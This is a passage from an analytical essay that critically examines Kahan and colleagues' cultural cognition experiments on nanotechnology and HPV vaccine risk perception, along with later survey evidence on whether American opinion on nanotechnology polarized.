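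A regression on the same answers raises another doubt. Among people who had read the arguments, neither worldview scale had a significant effect once the researchers controlled for party, ideology, prior knowledge and fear of environmental risks. Fear of global warming and nuclear power predicted concern about nanotechnology better than worldview did, and predicted it more strongly among people who had read the arguments than among those who had not. In the theory, worldviews are a source of such fears, so controlling for the fears may hide part of worldview's effect. Still, the simplest description of stage 1 is that people who already worried about the environment came to worry more about nanotechnology.

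The results supported the familiarity hypothesis no better than the earlier ones had. Among people who knew little or nothing about nanotechnology beforehand, concern was 3.67 without the arguments and 3.64 with them. Among those who knew a moderate amount or a lot, it was 3.35 without the arguments and 2.73 with them. This apparent shift toward approval is large, but these people made up only 8% of the sample, or roughly 30 in each group, and in 2006 the best-informed people had moved slightly the other way.

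### How the researchers signaled an expert's values

In stage 2, about 800 other people read the same two arguments. This time each argument appeared under a photograph of a man and a list of four books he had supposedly written. The survey described him as a policy expert at a major university. The books were meant to show what sort of society he preferred, and none was about nanotechnology.

| Expert's worldview | Two of his four books |
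|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | *The War on American Manhood*; *Why Big Government Doesn't Work* |
| Hierarchical communitarian | *The Crisis of Authority*; *The Limits of Individual Rights* |
| Egalitarian individualist | *A Free Market Defense of Workplace Equality*; *Stop Treating Us Like Infants* |
| Egalitarian communitarian | *Three Social Evils*; *People Before Profit!* |

The group used the same four men in a study of vaccination. *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) explains how the researchers created them. Volunteers who would not take part in the main experiment first saw a photograph alone and guessed how the man would answer the worldview questions. The researchers then added book titles and tested several versions until volunteers reliably matched each man with a different one of the four worldviews. Three of the photographs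 showed law professors unknown to the public, and the fourth came from a stock collection. All four men were white, so that differences in race or sex could not affect how much people trusted them. Kahan (2010), in *Fixing the communications failure* in *Nature*, mentions that one might wear a suit and have gray hair while another had a beard and a denim shirt.

The researchers expected these cues to matter because they thought people find those who share their values more credible. They called this mental shortcut the cultural credibility heuristic. If it is strong, the speaker's values could either reinforce or counteract the reader's own leaning.

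### What happened when the experts took sides

In the expected arrangement, an egalitarian expert argued for suspending development and a hierarchist expert argued for continuing it. In the reversed arrangement, they swapped positions. In the last arrangement, an expert's place on the hierarchy scale did not predict his position. The table shows average concern about risk in each arrangement, with the two from stage 1 for comparison.

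| Who made the arguments | Hierarchists | Egalitarians | Egalitarians minus hierarchists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 3.65 | 3.65 | 0.00 |
| Unnamed sources | 3.64 | 3.70 | 0.06 |
| Experts on the expected sides | 3.59 | 3.76 | 0.17 |
| Experts on the reversed sides | 3.64 | 3.34 | −0.30 |
| No link between values and position | 3.64 | 3.67 | 0.03 |

When the experts took the expected sides, the gap in worry between egalitarians and hierarchists was nearly three times as wide as with unnamed sources, though still small. When the experts switched sides, egalitarians became clearly less worried than hierarchists. When the experts' values did not predict their positions, the gap almost disappeared.

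Nearly all the change came from egalitarians. Their concern was 0.42 points lower in the reversed arrangement than in the expected one, while hierarchists' concern was only 0.05 points higher. The researchers describe the two groups as swapping positions. Their order did reverse, but this description could suggest that both groups followed the expert who resembled them, and the averages show this clearly only for egalitarians.

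The sample sizes also limit what these comparisons can show. Four experts and two arguments allow twelve pairings. If all twelve were equally common, as the design of the vaccine study suggests, about 270 people saw the experts on the expected sides and another 270 saw them on the reversed sides. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.9, the gap in each arrangement has a standard error of about 0.11. The swing of 0.47 between the two arrangements is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The increase from 0.06 with unnamed sources to 0.17 with experts on the expected sides could easily be chance. So there is good evidence that the experts' values affected people's answers, but little evidence on this scale that experts on the expected sides divide people more than unnamed sources do.

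Braman and colleagues report that when an egalitarian communitarian expert argued for suspending development and a hierarchical individualist expert argued for continuing it, communitarians averaged 3.70 and individualists 3.28. This gap of 0.42 was more than twice the 0.19 gap with unattributed arguments, mainly because individualists had become less worried. The gap was 0.13 or less when the experts swapped positions or when their positions were not linked to individualism.

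This looks like a stronger result, but the researchers add that other pairings had less dramatic effects. If they used each pairing equally often, fewer than 70 people saw this one, or about 35 on each side of the individualism scale. It is also unclear which pair this was, because the paper's graph is labeled with an egalitarian individualist where the text has a hierarchical one. The pattern is plausible and fits the rest of the experiment, but the figure of 0.42 could easily be far from the true value.

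Braman and colleagues conclude that the speaker's values matter more than biased assimilation of the arguments. They suggest two explanations. People may assume that an expert who shares their outlook knows more than they could learn from two short paragraphs, and they may also take his position as a sign of what others like them believe and adopt it to stay in agreement with their group. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the researchers did not ask people how knowledgeable or honest they thought the experts were.

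The first explanation makes the behavior look fairly sensible. The two experts had equal credentials, and both were recommending a policy. Whether to accept an uncertain hazard for large benefits depends partly on people's values, so it is reasonable for them to give more weight to an adviser who shares them. This deference becomes a mistake when people extend it to factual questions on which the adviser's values are no guide. The seven statements combined questions of value and fact, so the results don't show how often people made that mistake.

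### Advocacy pluralism

The researchers based their main practical proposal, advocacy pluralism, on the arrangement in which values did not predict positions. This is a debate in which people see advocates with varied values on each side. A hierarchist in such a debate can't identify the hierarchist position by looking at who holds it, because other hierarchists disagree. The researchers expected people to pay more attention to the arguments as a result, but did not expect them to agree. Some participants in this arrangement remained worried and others did not, but hierarchists were about as likely as egalitarians to be worried.

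The experiment tested this idea only indirectly. Each person read one man's argument for suspension and another man's argument against it, rather than watching a debate with several hierarchists and egalitarians on each side. The researchers did remove the contrast between the two speakers' values, and doing so is an important part of advocacy pluralism. But the full arrangement might work better, because people would see someone like themselves on each side, or worse, because they would have more speakers to choose from.

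There was also little polarization for it to reduce. On the hierarchy scale, arguments without named speakers had produced a gap of only 0.06, so a gap of 0.03 shows mainly that the speakers did not widen it. A subject on which the arguments alone divide people would provide a harder test, and the group's study of vaccination was such a test.

### The HPV vaccine study

Human papillomavirus, or HPV, spreads through sexual contact and is the leading cause of cervical cancer. In 2006 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended vaccinating all girls at the age of 11 or 12. Proposals to make the vaccine compulsory for schoolgirls met fierce opposition. Kahan, Braman and colleagues expected hierarchists to see more danger in the vaccine because the program seemed to condone sex outside traditional norms, and individualists to do so because vaccination would be compulsory. Hierarchical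 individualists were therefore likely to be the more worried group, the reverse of the prediction for nanotechnology.

The study, published in *Law and Human Behavior* in 2010, had 1,538 participants. Of these, 254 read no arguments, 252 read arguments for and against vaccination with no named source, and 1,032 read the same arguments attributed to two of the four fictional experts. Participants rated on a four-point scale how far they thought the risks exceeded the benefits. The researchers used regressions to estimate how a moderately typical member of each group would answer, meaning someone one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales.

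| Who made the arguments | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Unnamed sources | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Experts on the expected sides | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Experts on the reversed sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Experts equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

The arguments alone increased the gap by 0.41, with a standard error of 0.15, which is firmer evidence of polarization than either nanotechnology experiment had provided. Both groups became more worried about the vaccine after reading the arguments, which the researchers had tried to balance, but hierarchical individualists moved further.

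When experts argued the sides people expected of them, the gap widened to 0.83. When the experts switched sides, the gap was 0.16, the same as without any arguments, but it did not reverse as it had for nanotechnology. People probably had firmer leanings about a compulsory vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus than about nanotechnology, and the speakers had to work against those leanings.

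The last row of the table, which bears on advocacy pluralism, shows a gap of 0.50. This is much smaller than the 0.83 when speakers took the expected sides, and Kahan and colleagues present it as support for pluralistic debate. But it is only slightly below the 0.57 that unnamed arguments produced, and about three times the gap among people who had read nothing. When the arguments themselves divide people, neutral speakers seem to keep the speakers' identities from adding to the division but to leave the rest of it in place.

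Even this estimate is less direct than it looks, because the researchers assumed that an expert's influence increases linearly with how close his values are to the reader's. They calculated the estimates for the expected and reversed sides at the two ends of that line, and the estimate for equally close experts at its midpoint. The last row must therefore fall halfway between the other two, apart from rounding, regardless of how people who saw evenly matched experts answered.

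Kahan's group, the Cultural Cognition Project, later used the study in *Key Insight* to explain why the HPV vaccine was disputed when the hepatitis B vaccine was not, though both protect against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer. Most US states had added the hepatitis B vaccine to their schedules without controversy, and its vaccination rates were above 90% while legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine. Most parents had heard of the hepatitis B vaccine from their children's doctors, who generally recommended it whatever their own values. They heard of the HPV vaccine from partisan news coverage of a campaign to make it compulsory, in which experts with visibly different values opposed each other. The manufacturer, Merck, had started that campaign to secure its market before a competitor's vaccine gained approval.

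The comparison supports the view that a technology's first public spokesmen can determine whether it becomes a cultural issue. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because the vaccines differed in other ways. Regulators had first approved the HPV vaccine for girls only, and the recommended age was close to the start of adolescence, so the vaccine might have provoked a dispute even if every parent had heard of it from a doctor.

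### One text inside four news stories

The group's other experiment was about framing, which they define as a feature of presentation that changes the effect of information but is logically unrelated to it. One of their earlier studies, on global warming, had suggested that framing could reduce bias. Individualists who read that nuclear power could help solve the problem were more willing to accept the scientific evidence than individualists who read that solving it would require stricter pollution rules. Kahan's group reasoned that people consider information more openly when its presentation affirms their values instead of threatening them.

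The report that Kahan and Rejeski issued in April 2009 contains the nanotechnology version. The survey firm Polimetrix drew 1,600 American adults from its online panel between April 27 and 30, 2008, and 85% of them knew little or nothing about nanotechnology. Each person read one of four invented newspaper stories about a report in which scientists called for more research. All the stories contained a shaded box with the definition and the balanced paragraphs from 2006. The headline and the first and last paragraphs differed, and emphasized one of these uses:

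- consumer goods, which the researchers expected to please hierarchical individualists and to bother egalitarian communitarians
- protecting the environment by helping government monitor industrial pollution, which they expected to have the opposite effect
- cleaning the environment for profit, which they expected to please both groups
- national security, through the detection of chemical and biological weapons, which they expected to please hierarchists and bother individualists

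Readers then rated three statements on a six-point scale: that the benefits of nanotechnology are likely to be large, that its risks are likely to be large, and that the benefits will outweigh the risks. Higher scores again mean more concern. For the main comparison, the researchers used only the white men among the hierarchical individualists, because earlier studies had found that such men worry least about environmental and technological hazards.

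| Use that the story emphasized | Everyone | White male hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 3.06 | 2.74 | 3.03 | 0.29 |
| Monitoring pollution | 3.13 | 3.18 | 3.01 | −0.17 |
| Cleaning the environment for profit | 3.17 | 2.89 | 3.14 | 0.25 |
| National security | 3.26 | 2.99 | 3.36 | 0.37 |

The results for the first two stories partly matched the predictions. After reading about consumer goods, 49% of white male hierarchical individualists agreed that the risks were likely to be large, compared with 62% after reading about pollution monitoring. The gap between them and egalitarian communitarians reversed with the monitoring story, but the reversed gap was not statistically significant, according to a note to the report, so the safe conclusion is that the monitoring story eliminated the difference.

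Egalitarian communitarians, however, hardly reacted to the change of story. They averaged 3.03 with consumer goods and 3.01 with pollution monitoring, and about 60% with each story thought the risks were likely to be large. Kahan and Rejeski state in their preface that emphasizing consumer goods makes people with egalitarian and communitarian values see greater risks. In the *Nature* article, Kahan advises communicators to mention environmental uses because egalitarians will then be less inclined to dismiss evidence that nanotechnology is safe. These averages give little support to either claim. The story about cleaning the environment for profit, at 3.14, left egalitarian communitarians a little more worried than the one about consumer goods.

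The role of worldview is also hard to judge because the table compares white men from one worldview with men and women of all races from another. With the consumer story, men of all worldviews averaged 2.82 and women 3.26. The white male hierarchical individualists, at 2.74, were only slightly less worried than men in general. Hierarchical individualists as a whole averaged 3.00, almost the same as egalitarian communitarians, so those who were not white men averaged about 3.30. Sex and race could account for most of the 0.29 gap in the table.

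The same objection is weaker against the difference between stories. Concern was higher with the pollution-monitoring story than with the consumer-goods story, by 0.44 among white male hierarchical individualists and by about 0.15 among all other men. The story seems to have mattered more to men with this worldview, as the theory predicts. But the finding covers fewer than 80 people per story and only one of the two groups whose responses the researchers set out to explain.

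### The frame that was meant to please everyone

The story about cleaning the environment for profit borrowed a theme that environmentalists were using to appeal to business, under the slogan "green to gold". It described new market opportunities for firms that would use commercially developed nanotechnology to clean the environment. The researchers hoped that hierarchical individualists would like the commerce and that egalitarian communitarians would like the clean environment. If so, each group would be less worried than after the story that threatened its values.

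White male hierarchical individualists did score lower than with the monitoring story, at 2.89 against 3.18. Kahan and colleagues overlook this partial success in their discussion when they describe the frame as threatening to both sides. Egalitarian communitarians scored 3.14, against 3.03 with the consumer story, a difference small enough to be chance but in the wrong direction. The gap between the two groups was therefore 0.25, close to the 0.29 with the consumer story. Kahan and colleagues suggest that combining markets and environmentalism may not reassure both groups about nanotechnology, or that something in their particular story may have spoiled the effect.

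An earlier experiment gave some reason for doubt. Schütz and Wiedemann (2008), in *Framing effects on risk perception of nanotechnology*, found that people's view of the risk depended on whether a text associated the technology with large multinational companies or with small and medium-sized ones, but not on whether it emphasized health, economic or environmental benefits. Readers may care more about who gains from a technology than about its purpose. If so, egalitarian communitarians could have read the story about firms and market opportunities as another story about business, with cleaner water as the product.

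### The frames that made nanotechnology seem riskier

The second surprise was that average concern about nanotechnology was higher when a story described it as a protection against serious dangers, which one would expect to make it look more useful and perhaps safer. Compared with the consumer story, it was 0.20 points higher with the national security story, a significant difference, and 0.11 points higher with the story about cleaning the environment, which was only marginally significant (p = .08). With the national security story, between 63% and 73% of each group thought the risks of nanotechnology were likely to be large.

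These two stories mentioned arsenic in groundwater and attacks with biological and chemical weapons, which are far more vivid than anything in the consumer story. The researchers suspect that anxiety about those dangers made people more fearful of nanotechnology too. This explanation fits their wider view that quick feelings shape judgments of risk, but they present it as a conjecture and did not measure anxiety.

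Another possible explanation is that the story about national security drew attention to a sentence in the text. The balanced paragraph on risks, which appeared in all four stories, ended with the threat that monitoring devices might pose to national security. Readers may therefore have become more concerned about a danger of nanotechnology that the text did describe. The prediction that this story would divide hierarchists from individualists also failed. Egalitarian communitarians reacted most, with an average of 3.36, the highest of any story.

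None of the averages in the table is above the midpoint of 3.5, so on average people remained on the favorable side even after reading about weapons. The researchers nevertheless warn that such frames could cause people to see the risks of nanotechnology as outweighing its benefits. A more serious limitation is that no group read the balanced text without a story around it, so the experiment can only compare the stories with one another. The security story may have raised concern, the consumer story may have lowered it, or both. For the same reason, the experiment can't establish whether any frame increased or reduced polarization compared with plain information.

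### How far these results apply to real debate

Kahan and Rejeski write that the studies were done under specialized laboratory conditions, which made them suitable for showing that cultural cognition can affect views of nanotechnology, but not for designing a campaign. They call for field experiments with real applications, actual data, and real rather than fictional experts.

The fictional experts are probably the largest difference. Participants learned nothing about these men except their looks, their employer and a list of books, such as *The War on American Manhood*, that made their politics obvious. Few real scientists are so easy to place politically, and people usually know other things about a public figure, such as his field, his record or who pays him. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the weight that people give to an expert's values. But real advocates repeat themselves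 for years, and allies and opponents keep pointing out whose side they are on, so a single exposure to two short paragraphs could understate that effect. The studies measured opinions immediately after reading, so they don't show whether the effect grows or fades.

Braman and colleagues consider the most striking arrangement impractical because a complete reversal of the expected sides is unlikely outside the laboratory. In the vaccine study, Kahan and colleagues warn that trying to stage one could backfire. People know that interested parties want trusted figures to speak for them, and if they suspect manipulation they may conclude that the case is weak. Something similar happened in Texas in 2007, when the conservative governor Rick Perry ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls. Observers thought that support from such a politician might soften opposition elsewhere. After it emerged that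 Merck had contributed to his re-election campaign, the legislature overturned the order.

Advocacy pluralism avoids this problem if the advocates sincerely hold their positions, because organizers can then be open about what they are doing. It is easiest to arrange in structured settings, such as citizens' panels, where someone chooses the speakers. In open debate, whether about nanotechnology or AI, a campaign can choose its own spokesmen but can't control who else joins its side. Braman and colleagues point out that advocates are subject to cultural cognition too. If values influence which position an expert takes, experts will tend to end up on the side their values would predict, without anyone planning it. The researchers therefore thought pluralism necessary but probably insufficient, and hoped that framing would make it easier to sustain. A year later, their framing experiment had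 failed to find such a frame.

In his 2010 article, Kahan recommended having a diverse set of experts vouch for sound information. None of the experiments tested this, because every participant who saw experts saw two who disagreed. The studies therefore don't show what happens when experts with different values all support the same conclusion, as in the story of the hepatitis B vaccine. This matters for expert-baseline messaging because a consensus message is meant to convey that kind of agreement. The results make it plausible, but do not directly show, that such a message would divide people less if the experts behind it were visibly diverse.

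In 2009, Kahan and Rejeski recommended that every major government and university nanotechnology program include research on risk communication. They wanted that research to concentrate on framing, which they called the most promising strategy, and to take place within real nanotechnology projects, where scientists would be explaining their own work. The preference for framing is odd, because the messenger experiment had come much closer to reducing polarization. They reasoned in part that frames had proved unpredictable, so a well-meant message about environmental benefits might increase conflict if nobody tested it first. That is a good argument for testing messages, but it gives little reason to expect that the tests will find one that works.

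Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Consumer outlook*, a 2012 paper from an Australian state agency, used nanotechnology as a case study and found little evidence that governments were following the project's advice. It lists several likely reasons, including the political risk, the work involved, and the strategy's unrealistic assumptions about the mass media.

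## What happened to public opinion on nanotechnology after 2009

Kahan's group warned in 2009 that nanotechnology could become a source of cultural conflict, as nuclear power and global warming had. In a brief on the Pew Charitable Trusts website, Kahan argued that people seek out and judge information in ways that suit their values, and that these tendencies "naturally polarize them" over nanotechnology's risks and benefits. The group described this as only one possible future, and there is no sign that it happened. Most Americans continued to know little about nanotechnology, and by 2014 their views of its risks were almost unrelated to their politics.

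### Awareness and opinion from 2006 to 2018

The Hart polls and the General Social Survey both tracked how much Americans had heard about nanotechnology. The General Social Survey is a long-running study of American adults by a research center at the University of Chicago.

| Year | Heard nothing (General Social Survey) | Heard just a little or nothing (General Social Survey) | Heard a lot or some (Hart) |
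|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 54% | 78% | 30% |
| 2008 | 50% | 77% | 24% |
| 2009 | – | – | 31% |
| 2010 | 46% | 75% | – |

The General Social Survey percentages are unweighted and come from the counts in its *nanotech* record. The later Hart figures come from Glass, who wrote for a network of science museums, and from Technology Law Source's *Survey Says* (2009). The share of Americans who had heard nothing about nanotechnology fell by eight points in four years, but three-quarters had still heard little or nothing at the end. In Germany, too, most of the 750 people whom Vandermoere, Blanchemanche and colleagues surveyed for *The morality of attitudes toward nanotechnology* (2010) were unfamiliar with the subject.

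Meanwhile, the number of nanotechnology products on the market nearly quadrupled between the 2006 and 2008 Hart polls, according to Glass, and later reached about 2,000. People could easily buy a sunscreen or a stain-resistant shirt without learning that it involved nanotechnology.

Interviewers for the General Social Survey also asked whether the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh the harmful results, and recorded "about equal" only when people volunteered that answer. The National Science Board's *Public assessment of the benefits and harms of nanotechnology, by respondent characteristic* (2018) gives the answers for four years.

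| Year | Benefits greater | About equal | Harms greater | Don't know | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 40% | 19% | 9% | 32% | 1,864 |
| 2008 | 39% | 13% | 9% | 40% | 2,021 |
| 2010 | 37% | 9% | 11% | 43% | 963 |
| 2016 | 50% | 10% | 18% | 21% | 911 |

Between 2006 and 2010, the shares of people who saw more benefit than harm, or more harm than benefit, barely changed, while "about equal" fell by ten points and "don't know" rose by eleven. By 2016, the "don't know" share had halved. The share who saw more benefit had risen by 13 points and the share who saw more harm by 7, so the new opinions were favorable by almost two to one. But the share who saw more harm than benefit had doubled since 2006. Even among people with an opinion, it rose from 13% to 23%.

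Opinion had therefore spread out, as fewer people saw benefits and harms as equal. Polarization in the sense used here requires particular groups to move apart, and the groups in the table did not clearly do so. The share who saw more benefit minus the share who saw more harm was 41 points for men and 24 for women in 2006, and 45 and 22 in 2016. With about 400 men and 500 women in the later survey, chance could easily account for the slightly wider gap. The gap by scientific knowledge was much larger but stable, with the best-informed quarter of the sample 62 points above the least-informed quarter in 2006 and 59 points above it in 2016.

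These surveys relied on one summary question, as the 2006 experiment did. Binder (2011) criticizes such questions, which ask people to combine different judgments into one. Questions about risk alone can make the public look more worried. In an Australian survey, *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, 66% of the public considered nanotechnology a risk to their health, compared with 27% of academics. For its use in food, the figures were 85% and 55%. These numbers don't contradict the American ones, since people who think something carries a risk may still think it worthwhile. But they suggest that opinion can be favorable on balance even when many people are worried.

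There is also evidence that Americans had not developed distinct views of nanotechnology even by 2016. In *The Relationship between General and Specific Attitudes about S&T* (2018), the National Science Board reports that people's views of nanotechnology followed their general attitudes to science somewhat more closely than their views of nuclear energy or genetically modified food did. The Board attributes this to people relying on their general attitudes when a technology is new to them.

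General Social Survey interviewers last asked the question about nanotechnology's benefits and harms in 2018, according to the survey's *nanowill* record. The National Science Board had covered nanotechnology in earlier reports on public attitudes but left it out of the next one. The Board would probably have kept the subject if there had been a bitter public dispute about it.

### Division by politics

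The most direct evidence on polarization comes from a survey in April and May 2014, in which about 1,800 Americans rated the seriousness of various risks from "none at all" to "extremely high". Kahan's *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance* correlates their answers with a measure of political outlook that combines party and ideology. A correlation of 0 means that politics and concern are unrelated, and a negative correlation means that conservatives worry less.

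| Risk | Correlation with conservative, Republican outlook |
|---|---|
| Global warming | −0.65 |
| Private gun possession | −0.55 |
| Fracking | −0.50 |
| Nanotechnology, genetically modified food, artificial sweeteners, food colorings, cell phone radio waves, power lines | between −0.11 and 0.04 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for. Politics accounted for about 42% of the variation in concern about global warming and at most about 1% of the variation in concern about nanotechnology.

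Kahan also found that liberals and conservatives who understood science well disagreed about global warming even more than those who understood little, but tended to agree about the risks in the last row. People who understood science well were presumably also the most likely to have read about nanotechnology, so if ordinary exposure to information about it had been dividing Americans politically, the division should have appeared among them first.

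The comparison is limited because it uses politics instead of worldview. The best-established gap in the 2006 and 2007 experiments was between individualists and communitarians, and a measure of party and ideology could miss part of such a gap. Still, it would hardly have missed a controversy like the one over nuclear power.

### What other researchers found about values and information

Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 surveys from Europe, North America and Japan in a review published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in September 2009. According to Pacific Standard's *The Public Will Walk With Nanotech*, they found that people on the whole expected more benefits than risks, and that those familiar with nanotechnology judged it more favorably. The review confirmed the correlation behind the familiarity hypothesis but did not show what caused it. They also thought opinion was easily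 changed. In *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009), a University of California news release, Satterfield said judgments "could go either way".

Several studies found that values shaped views of nanotechnology, but the most important value was often religion, which Kahan's scales do not measure. Dietram Scheufele and Elizabeth Corley led a 2007 survey of Americans that repeated questions from a 2006 European survey. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 54% of people in Britain, 63% in Germany and 72% in France found nanotechnology morally acceptable, while Americans were much less accepting. *Religious beliefs and public attitudes toward nanotechnology*, the team's published article by Ho, Dalrymple and colleagues, reports that moral views varied with how religious each country was, even after allowing for national differences in research output and school science scores.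 A comparison between countries can't establish that religion is the cause, because religious and secular countries differ in many other ways.

Another of the team's findings is closer to Kahan's. Less religious people who saw benefits in nanotechnology consistently viewed it more positively, but this link was significantly weaker among more religious people, according to Nanowerk (2008). The researchers called religion a filter because the same belief about benefits seemed to affect some people's views less than others'. This supports the general idea that values affect how people interpret information. But the researchers did not give anyone information and observe the result, so the finding doesn't show that reading about nanotechnology makes religious and secular people disagree more.

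In *A multilevel model of risk and benefit perception*, Shih, Scheufele and Corley (2009) found that across the United States and 20 European countries, a country's prevailing worldviews were related to how its people saw nanotechnology, and also changed how much a person's own religiosity and trust mattered. An American telephone survey of 1,100 people, summarized in the review *Consumer acceptance of and willingness to pay for food nanotechnology*, found that views about social justice usually mattered too, which fits the prediction that egalitarians will be warier of technology. The survey also found that people's judgments depended heavily on the particular application, which may matter as much as their own values and traits.

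Trust is a rival explanation for some of these results. Surveys repeatedly found that people who trusted scientists, regulators and business leaders viewed nanotechnology more favorably, according to the review *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*. Worldview may influence whom people trust, as in the group's experiment with fictional experts. But people also trust or distrust institutions because of how those institutions have behaved, which has nothing to do with cultural cognition.

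In 2011, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen published an experiment closer in form to Kahan's. They gave people arguments about carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food, some with factual evidence and some without. The facts added little to the arguments' persuasiveness, and people who had already formed a clear opinion judged later facts in a way that favored it. This is good support for biased assimilation of information about a new technology, but weaker support for Kahan's more specific claim, because the bias came from opinions that people had only recently formed, whatever their worldview.

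This work strengthens the evidence that values affect opinions of nanotechnology. But the surveys each measured opinions without varying what people had read, so they do not confirm that balanced information polarizes people with different worldviews.

### Kahan's account of risks that divide people and risks that don't

In later essays, Kahan asks why so few technologies become divisive, a question the early experiments had left open. He argues that researchers had made it harder to answer by studying only the controversies. To learn why people disagree about global warming, researchers also have to look at the far larger number of subjects on which people could disagree but do not, such as pasteurized milk or medical X-rays. Kahan calls the failure to do so "ignoring the denominator".

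This comparison counts against several popular explanations. Americans understand the science of X-rays no better than the science of climate, so ignorance can't explain the difference in how they react to them. Scientists were no clearer about the thinning of the ozone layer than about global warming, yet only global warming remained controversial. Misleading advocacy isn't enough to create a controversy either. Opponents of genetically modified food spent $25 million on referendums to require labels in Oregon, Washington and California, and lost all three. After twenty years of such campaigns, fewer than half of Americans knew that these foods were on sale. Similar efforts in Europe produced widespread anxiety and kept the products off the market.

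Kahan's own explanation starts from the fact that nobody can check most of the science they depend on. People instead learn to recognize who knows what, largely by watching others who share their outlook. Someone who sees a friend and a brother-in-law eating corn chips without worrying assumes that corn chips are safe, and may never find out that the corn is genetically modified. This usually works, because every large cultural group includes people who understand science well and whose judgment spreads to the rest, so groups that rely on different people mostly reach the same beliefs.

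The process fails when a position on a factual question comes to signal membership in one group and opposition to another. One person's opinion about global warming has no noticeable effect on the climate, but a person who disagrees with friends on the subject can lose their respect. People then have more to gain from agreeing with their group than from being right, and those who reason best are the most skilled at finding reasons to agree. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. On his account, opinions about nanotechnology never came to signal group membership, so the process kept working.

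The theory fits the pattern of the 2014 survey well but is hard to reconcile with the nanotechnology experiment. In 2006 views on nanotechnology did not signal membership in any group, and the worldview groups barely differed without the balanced text. If polarization needs a subject that already divides groups, the text should not have polarized them. Yet Kahan cites the experiment as evidence for identity-protective cognition in the same essay that lists nanotechnology among the unpolarized risks. Older associations with industry, or general attitudes toward risk, could have produced the effect even if views on nanotechnology did not signal group membership.

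The theory is also easier to apply after a controversy has begun than before. The clearest sign that a subject has become a badge of group identity is that groups disagree about it, but that disagreement is what the theory is supposed to explain. To predict a controversy, researchers would need to detect these meanings before the disagreement appeared. Kahan acknowledges that some conflicts arise by accident and that others are provoked for strategic gain.

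He goes too far in writing that activists had spent more than a decade trying to make the public fear nanotechnology "with zero success". They failed to create a mass movement or a partisan dispute, but the share of Americans who expected more harm than benefit rose from 9% to 18% between 2006 and 2016, and nobody has shown that the activists had no part in that increase.

### The synthetic biology comparison

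Synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, was even less familiar than nanotechnology. In the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' 2008 *Poll*, nearly nine in ten Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Like nanotechnology, it was a new industrial technology with uncertain hazards, so one might have expected hierarchists and individualists to be the least worried about it.

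Braman, Mandel and Kahan (2008), in *Cultural Cognition and Synthetic Biology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed 1,500 Americans and found that hierarchical, conservative and highly religious people were the most concerned about synthetic biology. The same groups usually doubt environmental dangers, including global warming. The researchers interpret both reactions as expressing a commitment to traditional authority, because doubting that industry is harming the climate defends industry's leaders, and worrying about artificial life defends a traditional view of who may create life.

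This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers reached it after seeing the result. It makes the theory harder to refute, since disagreement in either direction could count in its favor. It also shows the risk of predicting who will fear a technology from the fact that businesses will sell it, because much depends on what people think the technology is about.

Nanotechnology may have had both meanings at once. It should have appealed to conservatives as a source of industrial products, but the idea of rearranging nature atom by atom seems to have troubled religious people, many of whom are conservative. In the 2006 experiment, hierarchists and conservatives felt slightly worse about nanotechnology than other people did, which fits the second meaning. If the two reactions roughly canceled out, a survey would find little relation between politics and concern even though values were affecting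 individual opinions. No study has tested this directly.

### Why the conflict never came

Lack of attention is the simplest explanation and has the most evidence. Lee and Ho, in *The Perceived Familiarity Gap Hypothesis*, place nanotechnology at the start of the issue-attention cycle, when few people know about a subject, news coverage mostly describes its benefits, and the warnings come from scientists. Alarm usually follows a disaster or accident that draws coverage to the problems, and no such event had moved nanotechnology to the next stage. But inattention can't explain every subject that doesn't divide people politically, since cell phones and artificial sweeteners don't either and nearly everyone has heard of them.

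The absence of conflict among politicians probably helped. A 2016 Congressional Research Service primer listed the issues that legislators might consider, including research budgets, commercialization, safety, training and public understanding. These are mostly questions about how to run a research program, and a citizen could not easily have told from them which side to take. But this cause is hard to separate from the first, because politicians have little reason to fight over something that voters have never heard of. The missing link to group identity is also hard to separate out, because political conflict would have helped to create that link.

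The remaining possibility is that the laboratory effect was too small to matter, and the original numbers partly support this. Among the people who read the balanced text in 2006, Republicans scored 0.12 points higher than Democrats, and individualists scored 0.19 points higher than communitarians. With a standard deviation of 0.9, as assumed earlier, these gaps correspond to correlations of about 0.07 and 0.1. So even if every American had read the text and reacted as those 350 people did, nanotechnology would still have looked like one of the unpolarized risks in Kahan's 2014 survey. Only the simulated figures of 86% and 23% suggest a split closer to the one over global warming.

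The experiment is therefore compatible with the later record. It tested what happens when people read about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology, and most Americans never read anything of the kind, so the later lack of conflict doesn't show that the experimental result was wrong. The experiment also couldn't show that a conflict was coming. A conflict would have required many people to hear about the subject repeatedly, from sources they identified with one side, until a small difference grew into a large one. Kahan and his colleagues recognized most of these conditions but had no estimate of how likely they were. Their precedents, nuclear power and global warming, came from the small set of technologies that had already become controversial. Most technologies stay out of cultural conflict, so someone in 2009 who knew only that nanotechnology was new and obscure would have done better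 to predict that it would too.

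## Later tests of whether information drives people apart

Few people read about nanotechnology, so its history could not show whether information divides the public. From 2010 onward, Kahan's group studied subjects that Americans already argued about, above all climate change, and concluded that people judge evidence and experts according to their own values. Political scientists ran larger experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and other policies, and found that people with opposing views usually changed their opinions in the same direction when they read the same thing. The researchers often measured different things, so their results conflict less than their arguments suggest.

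### What counts as polarization

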